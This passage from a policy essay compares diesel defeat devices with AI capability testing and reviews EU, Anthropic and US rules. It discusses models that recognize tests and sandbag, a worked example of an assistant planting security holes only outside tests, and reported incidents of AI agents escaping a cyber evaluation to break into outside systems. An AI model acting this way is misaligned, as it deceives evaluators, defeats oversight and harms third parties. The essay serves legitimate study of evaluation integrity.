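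Ferrara counts contamination as a defeat device because the memorized question serves as the signal. Contamination does meet the conditions, but the model has no separate test mode, and a user who asked the same question would get the same good answer. The developer may not know that the training data contained the test questions. Contamination is closer to choosing gear ratios that suit the driving cycle.

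Including contamination also makes the definition of a defeat device hard to limit. Ferrara excludes a model that does worse on unfamiliar inputs, reasoning that the drop doesn't depend on any property of the input. But unfamiliarity is a property of the input. If memorized questions count as a signal, questions that resemble the training data could count too, and then almost every model would have a defeat device.

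A stricter definition would count only changes in behaviour that are caused by signs of a test while the task stays the same. Ferrara proposes a detection method along these lines, in which the tester varies one kind of cue at a time, such as the wording of the prompt, the technical data sent with it, who seems to be asking, or signs of monitoring. If behaviour changes sharply with one cue and hardly at all with the others, the model is probably using that cue to recognise a test. Testers can check a car in the same way by repeating a driving cycle with the steering wheel turned. Ferrara has not yet tried the method on real models, and he notes that it would miss any kind of cue the tester had not thought of.

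Weak elicitation falls outside the definition. If a tester provides poor tools or allows only one attempt, a model can score low without detecting the test or changing its behaviour. One could treat the tester's software as part of the system, as Ferrara does with Llama 4, where the switch was in which version received the questions. The definition would then cover a developer that secretly tests with one set-up and sells another, but not a product that is as limited as the test set-up and that only a determined attacker would improve.

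The easiest way to get a low score on a dangerous-capability test may be to prepare the AI model badly. The defeat device is a poor comparison for this. Test-cycle optimization is closer, although there the carmaker prepared its car as well as the rules allowed.

### What a passed test proves

Kovařík and colleagues show more precisely why test recognition matters. In their example, a company thinks a coding assistant is equally likely to be sound or to prefer planting security holes. The company tests the assistant 1,000 times and releases it for 10,000 uses only if the tests reveal no holes.

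If a bad assistant plants a hole in 1% of tasks at random, its chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. After a clean test, the odds that the assistant is bad fall below 1 in 20,000.

A bad assistant that recognizes every test will behave well during testing and misbehave in use. If the odds of having such an assistant were 50:50 before testing, they are still 50:50 after a clean result, and another million tests would not change them.

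A bad assistant that cannot tell tests from use risks being caught whenever it plants a hole. Suppose it gains only from planting holes, so that being released and working honestly is worth no more to it than being blocked. Its best plan is to plant a hole in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it will plant about ten holes in 10,000 uses. The test therefore blocks most bad assistants and keeps the rest from planting holes more often.

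Between these extremes, the assistant sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in real use. If such clues are common enough, its best plan may be to behave well until it sees one. In that case, more tests don't help either.

This is the strongest part of the comparison with cars, because the argument depends only on what the tested system can detect. Volkswagen's cars were like the assistant that recognizes every test, while a car in an RDE test is much closer to the one that cannot tell when it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues add that the argument applies even if an AI system has no consciousness or real desires. The system only has to act as if it were reasoning strategically, as the cars did.

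Some people expect developers to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues reply that both expectations depend on guesses about future methods. They also warn against relying on their own figures, because the example omits much of reality, such as holes the company fails to notice.

### Milligrams and test scores

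When Biewer and colleagues altered the driving cycle for a van, they could measure the increase in NOx emissions in milligrams and the drive's deviation from the official cycle in kilometres per hour. AI testers have no comparably accepted measure of how much one set of prompts and tools differs from another, and the units they do have can be unstable, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

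An exhaust analyser also measures the harmful emissions themselves, whereas a capability score shows only what the model achieved. Kovařík and colleagues point out that tests a system can recognize can establish a minimum for its ability but not a maximum. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, lacks a tool or is holding back.

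Car emissions tests have some of the same problems as AI capability tests. Different testers got widely different results for the Mercedes C-Class, and a clean result proves only that a car can run clean, as was the case with Volkswagen's laboratory results. Regulators dealt with these problems by specifying the test conditions in detail and then widening the range of conditions, and AI testers could do the same.

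A regulator knows roughly how people drive and can test a car in ordinary traffic, but an AI tester has to estimate what a skilled attacker will be able to do with tools that may not exist yet. A better unit of measurement would not remove that uncertainty.

### Wanting a high score and a low one

A diesel maker gained nothing from a high NOx reading, whereas an AI developer may want its model to score high in programming and low in hacking, even though the two require many of the same skills.

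This gives outsiders a check they lacked with diesel cars. If a model is among the best at writing software but very poor at finding flaws in it, they can ask how the developer tested its ability to find flaws. METR made a similar check when it used other benchmark scores to judge Sol.

The check can fail because a developer can give a model its best tools and many attempts on the programming test, give it neither on the hacking test, and report both results accurately. It also works less well for biological weapons if the missing skill is practical laboratory work, which ordinary benchmarks may not measure.

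Carmakers also had mixed incentives over their CO2 figures during the change to the WLTP, but neither was a reason to report the figures accurately.

### Test recognition that nobody designed

Volkswagen's engineers chose the curves that identified each driving cycle, but an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone deciding that it should. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple precedent. Researchers ran a population of digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and used a test to remove the variants that copied fastest. The organisms evolved to "play dead" in the test.

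The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current models can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated, and that in some experiments they scored lower when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

Ferrara suggests that training could produce this behaviour in three ways: models learn from text that discusses AI tests, training rewards whatever evaluators like, and developers favour models that do well on public benchmarks. He compares the result to camouflage, which natural selection produces without any animal planning it. He treats this as a working hypothesis because critics argue that the instructions in some experiments may have prompted the behaviour.

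If nobody designed the behaviour, investigators won't find an e-mail ordering it or a stored speed curve. American car law also defines a defeat device as an "element of design", a phrase that doesn't fit a learned habit well. But the law applies regardless of motive, as the Cadillac chip case showed, and a rule for AI could likewise hold a developer responsible for what its model does. Ferrara leaves open how the law should assign blame when no one installed the device.

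Another difference is that Volkswagen's managers knew what the software did, while an AI developer may be as mistaken about its model as any regulator. In that case, the developer has its own reason to look for the problem, at least when a wrong test result could hurt it.

### Developers who write their own thresholds

Carmakers cannot change the NOx limit, but AI developers write their own capability thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its thresholds and the promises attached to them several times.

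Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In this version, the company calls its detailed safety plans public goals rather than hard commitments.

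Promises to delay now depend partly on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says if the company is clearly ahead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. It may also pause in other situations but does not promise to.

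Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It also argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

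The policy's list of changes includes several others that affect when the company has to act or how it tests:

- In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also replaced a fixed share of computing power for elicitation, 1%, with a general duty to match the effort expected of attackers.
- In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes with moderate resources.
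- In May 2025, the month in which it activated its stricter safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves those safeguards had to stop.
- In April and July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research, and in May its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

The July revision shows how much can depend on wording. One way to cross the research threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified that it would not count a case where the overall pace stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that this has been difficult to define.

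The company published each of these changes with a reason, and the March 2025 change added a threshold, so they are not evidence that it moved a threshold to let a particular model through. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company is basically giving up hard commitments, but that saying so is more honest than silently breaking them later. A developer also has less need to lower a model's score if it can soften the consequences of a high one.

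Car limits were also subject to pressure, as the EU's first conformity factor showed. But cities could challenge that factor in court, and Parliament could vote on it. Anthropic's own board approves changes to the company's policy, in consultation with a trust the company set up.

### What outsiders can obtain

Outsiders can rent a car and test it without the maker's involvement, but many AI models run only on the developer's computers, so the developer receives every question an outsider asks and controls which version answers. Outsiders have no access to models that the developer uses only internally. A prototype car does little harm in the maker's garage, but Anthropic includes some internal models in its risk reports because they could pose serious risks before release.

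*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gives an auditor different answers from those it gives its users. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether they look like those of an honest system. The paper proves that if the company knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always pass both checks. Some set of answers is both fair and plausible, and a company that knows both standards can work out that set and send it.

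An auditor who relies on public data is therefore in much the same position as a regulator with a published driving cycle. The researchers recommend that auditors keep their comparison data private. Their result concerns fairness in yes-or-no decisions and assumes that the company can identify every audit question, which they call a worst case. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an experiment in detecting such manipulation from a single answer. The models it tested were also yes-or-no classifiers, with only five inputs, and were far simpler than a chatbot.

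Outsiders can test a model more thoroughly when its developer has published the weights. They can run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards and train it further, while independent car testers usually had to infer from the exhaust what the software did. With a hosted model, outsiders can still open ordinary accounts and compare the answers with those in an official test, but that reveals little about what the model could do without its safeguards.

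### Rare misuse and released weights

Excess NOx builds up over millions of ordinary trips, so a regulator can learn a lot by averaging emissions over a modest number of drives. The worst harm from an AI model might come from a handful of users, and averages are much less useful for detecting rare events. If a model fails 1,000 independent test attempts, its true success rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have a 5% chance of failing them all. At that rate, attackers who made 100,000 attempts under the same conditions could expect about 300 successes.

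Even when a model succeeds in a test, an attacker may still need materials, money or access to a target. Some harms from AI do build up through daily use, as pollution does. For the coding assistant that plants ten security holes in 10,000 tasks, for example, measuring an average rate makes more sense.

Correcting a mistake can be easier with AI models than with cars, or much harder, depending on whether the developer has published the model's weights. A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model for all its customers at once, whereas truck owners covered by the 1998 settlement could keep the old software until their next engine rebuild. But a developer cannot recall published weights, because anyone with a copy can keep using it and pass it on. If a better test later shows that the first one understated such a model's abilities, the result can be used to warn people about the danger,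 but the developer cannot take the model out of use.

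## Emissions-style safeguards in the rules for AI testing

After the diesel cases, Europe made carmakers disclose their emission strategies, tested cars on varied routes and let outsiders repeat the tests. By December 2026 the EU had AI rules that resembled most of these safeguards, but it had barely begun to enforce them. American safeguards depended more on companies' promises.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI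 among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed.

### Testing a model as hard as an attacker would

The Code has no counterpart to a driving cycle. Instead, it regulates how hard developers must try to draw out a model's abilities. Signatories must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that:

- "minimise the risk of under-elicitation"; and
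- "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)".

They can do this by changing the computing budget, tools and prompts, or by training the model further. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the "expected use context", for example by giving the model the tools it will have in their products.

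Under this rule, a developer could hardly justify giving the model only one attempt at a cyberattack in a test if real attackers could try ten times. But competent teams may disagree about what counts as "state-of-the-art" or what an attacker could achieve.

Developers still set their own thresholds. The Code requires these to be measurable and to include at least one level that the model has not reached. Developers must add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, and they may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable by their own criteria. Otherwise they must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. They must justify their criteria to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

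### Disclosing how the developer ran the test

American carmakers have to list their auxiliary emission control devices when they apply for a certificate. Signatories of the Code similarly have to send the AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and what access and resources the testers had.

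It must also include "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. The samples can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool broke. If a fault spoiled 30% of the runs, five samples would include at least one spoiled run 83% of the time. If it spoiled only 2%, the chance would be about 10%. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

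Testers must have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could make a model seem less capable than it is. OpenAI voluntarily ran this kind of check for puzzle games, and the Code requires it for dangerous-capability tests.

The full report goes to the AI Office, so the public depends on what developers choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's elicitation duty. It looks for details such as flexible token limits and results over several attempts.

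### Who chooses the outside tester

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models before release, but they choose these evaluators themselves. European carmakers likewise usually chose the technical service that tested their cars.

The evaluators should get much deeper access to the model than a renter gets to a car. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

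A developer can skip outside testing if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

A developer can also skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. This gives the developer another reason to want a low score, because a misleadingly low result could exempt the model from the outside evaluation most likely to expose the error. The developer must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, and it must justify the exemption to the AI Office.

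The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request source code, model weights and any other access that the developer's employees have. A developer can object to an expert but cannot choose one. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

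Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. If the Commission excluded everyone who had worked with a developer, it could lose some of the most experienced evaluators. The regulation requires the Commission to weigh these ties but does not automatically exclude anyone who has them.

### Tests the developer has not seen

Carmakers know the limits of Europe's on-road test but not the exact trip. The Code's requirement for "open-ended testing" that looks for unexpected behaviour is meant to provide some of this variety. However, the developer designs its own internal tests, so the Commission's evaluations are the closest equivalent to a trip the carmaker doesn't know in advance.

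The Commission can require a developer to turn off logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The Code also forbids signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. A developer with records of the tests could prepare its next model for the questions.

These rules hide the questions from the developer's staff, but the model still has to read them and may recognize from the wording that it is being tested.

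### Checks after release

After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This lets outsiders check whether early tests missed a dangerous ability, just as road tests let them check cars already in use. The duty does not apply to models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

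The Code also protects these evaluators from legal or technical retaliation if they meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

An evaluator who needs the version with the fewest safeguards still has to apply to the developer, which must publish its selection criteria.

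### Would a ban on defeat devices help?

The Code's evaluation rules call for developers to minimize deception by the model, but unlike car law, they do not ban defeat devices. Ferrara argues that using the term for AI would bring an established system of enforcement, including strict liability (liability without proof of fault), checks after sale and the right of third parties to sue. But calling a model a defeat device does not extend car law to it, so legislators would have to write these rules for AI. The diesel cases show that the rules' effect would depend heavily on their wording.

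A ban on recognizing tests, like the EU's clause for household products, would not suit AI models, because a developer may not know how to remove this ability if its model learned it in training. A better rule would prohibit developers from releasing a model they know changes its behaviour to get a better test result. Neither ban would cover a developer that gave the model poor tools for the test, so the elicitation duty is more important.

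### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

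In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. California's regulator used a similar power against Volkswagen when it threatened not to certify the next year's cars.

The AI Office prefers to start with cooperation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". Enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

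On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose company represents AI developers in dealings with EU authorities, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had accessed other organizations' systems.

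These incidents exposed a possible gap in the AI Act, which generally excludes testing before release. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers disagree. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a dangerous unreleased model.

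In mid-October, Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. Some news reports had already called the requests an investigation, but she described investigations as a possible next step.

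The AI Office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But the AI rules give a central authority the power to act on its own, whereas under the old system of car approvals it had to wait for the country that had approved the car.

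### American laws and promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they do not have to use any. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53, which suggests that a developer could meet many of the requirements of both with one document.

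In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary federal review of advanced AI models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

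The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which calls for the auditor to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do this without repeating any capability tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not prescribe a common testing method. The companies will develop standards together, much as carmakers helped write Europe's road test, but without a regulator leading the work.

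| Rule or promise | Who picks the outside tester? | What may the tester see? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, before release | The developer | Model internals and a version with few safeguards, where appropriate | The developer must reduce the risk or hold back the model, using its own criteria |
| Evaluation by the European Commission | The Commission | Up to everything that employees can access | The Commission can require changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |
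| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | Not specified | The developer must follow its own framework or risk a penalty |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | A board committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem, with no legal penalty |

In September 2026 Anthropic also promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators who work alongside the developer's staff might notice a badly prepared test that visitors would miss. But a company can withdraw or weaken a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its earlier commitment to pause development.

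### Approval before release

The AI Act does not require a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before its release. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring such approval in the United States, under a system based mainly on the certification of aircraft types. The system would cover any model whose planned training exceeded a set amount of computation.

The developer would first need permission to train the model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The regulator would allow the release only after the developer had performed the experiments and met every requirement.

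The Volkswagen case supports giving regulators this power, since the company confessed only after regulators threatened to withhold approval. But Volkswagen had also obtained approvals for years by lying, so a regulator that relied on an AI developer's own experiments could be deceived in the same way.

*Certified Safe* first identifies an enforcement problem: a developer might use a model without approval, for example inside the company. The proposal therefore calls for better ways to track computing power, oversight from early development onwards, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

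Whistleblowers may matter more for AI than they did for cars, because an employee could be the only witness to a deliberately weak test. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel and a complaint tool, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers. Volkswagen's engineers apparently took their early objections only to managers, so a reporting channel alone may not be enough.

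### Cost, security and immature tests

Twenty business days is a long time for a company racing to release a model, and larger token budgets and repeated attempts cost money. The EU Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a threshold based on computation may also catch safe models, and that heavy procedures could slow innovation. These are good reasons to limit the most expensive tests to the most capable models, but weaker reasons to exempt those models from testing, because their developers already spend enormous sums on training.

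Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. Someone could steal the weights or misuse a version without safeguards, and turning off the developer's logs makes it harder to find out who did it. The Code requires evaluators to have security protocols, and evaluators could do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises. The Hugging Face attack shows that a cyber test can cause harm if the model escapes, so tests that draw out more of a model's capabilities need stronger containment.

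The hardest objection to answer is that nobody yet knows how to measure dangerous abilities reliably. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes testing models at the upper limit of their abilities as "far from straightforward". *Certified Safe* lists several main unsolved problems, including how to write a complete list of safety requirements and how to design experiments that reliably demonstrate each one. Until researchers solve them, a fixed pass mark could give false confidence and encourage developers to tune their models to it.

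That argument is weaker against disclosure and independent access, which don't depend on an agreed score. European officials spent years waiting for a better road test when they could have run the existing laboratory test at 10 °C. An AI regulator can likewise ask for test records now and repeat a suspicious test with better tools.
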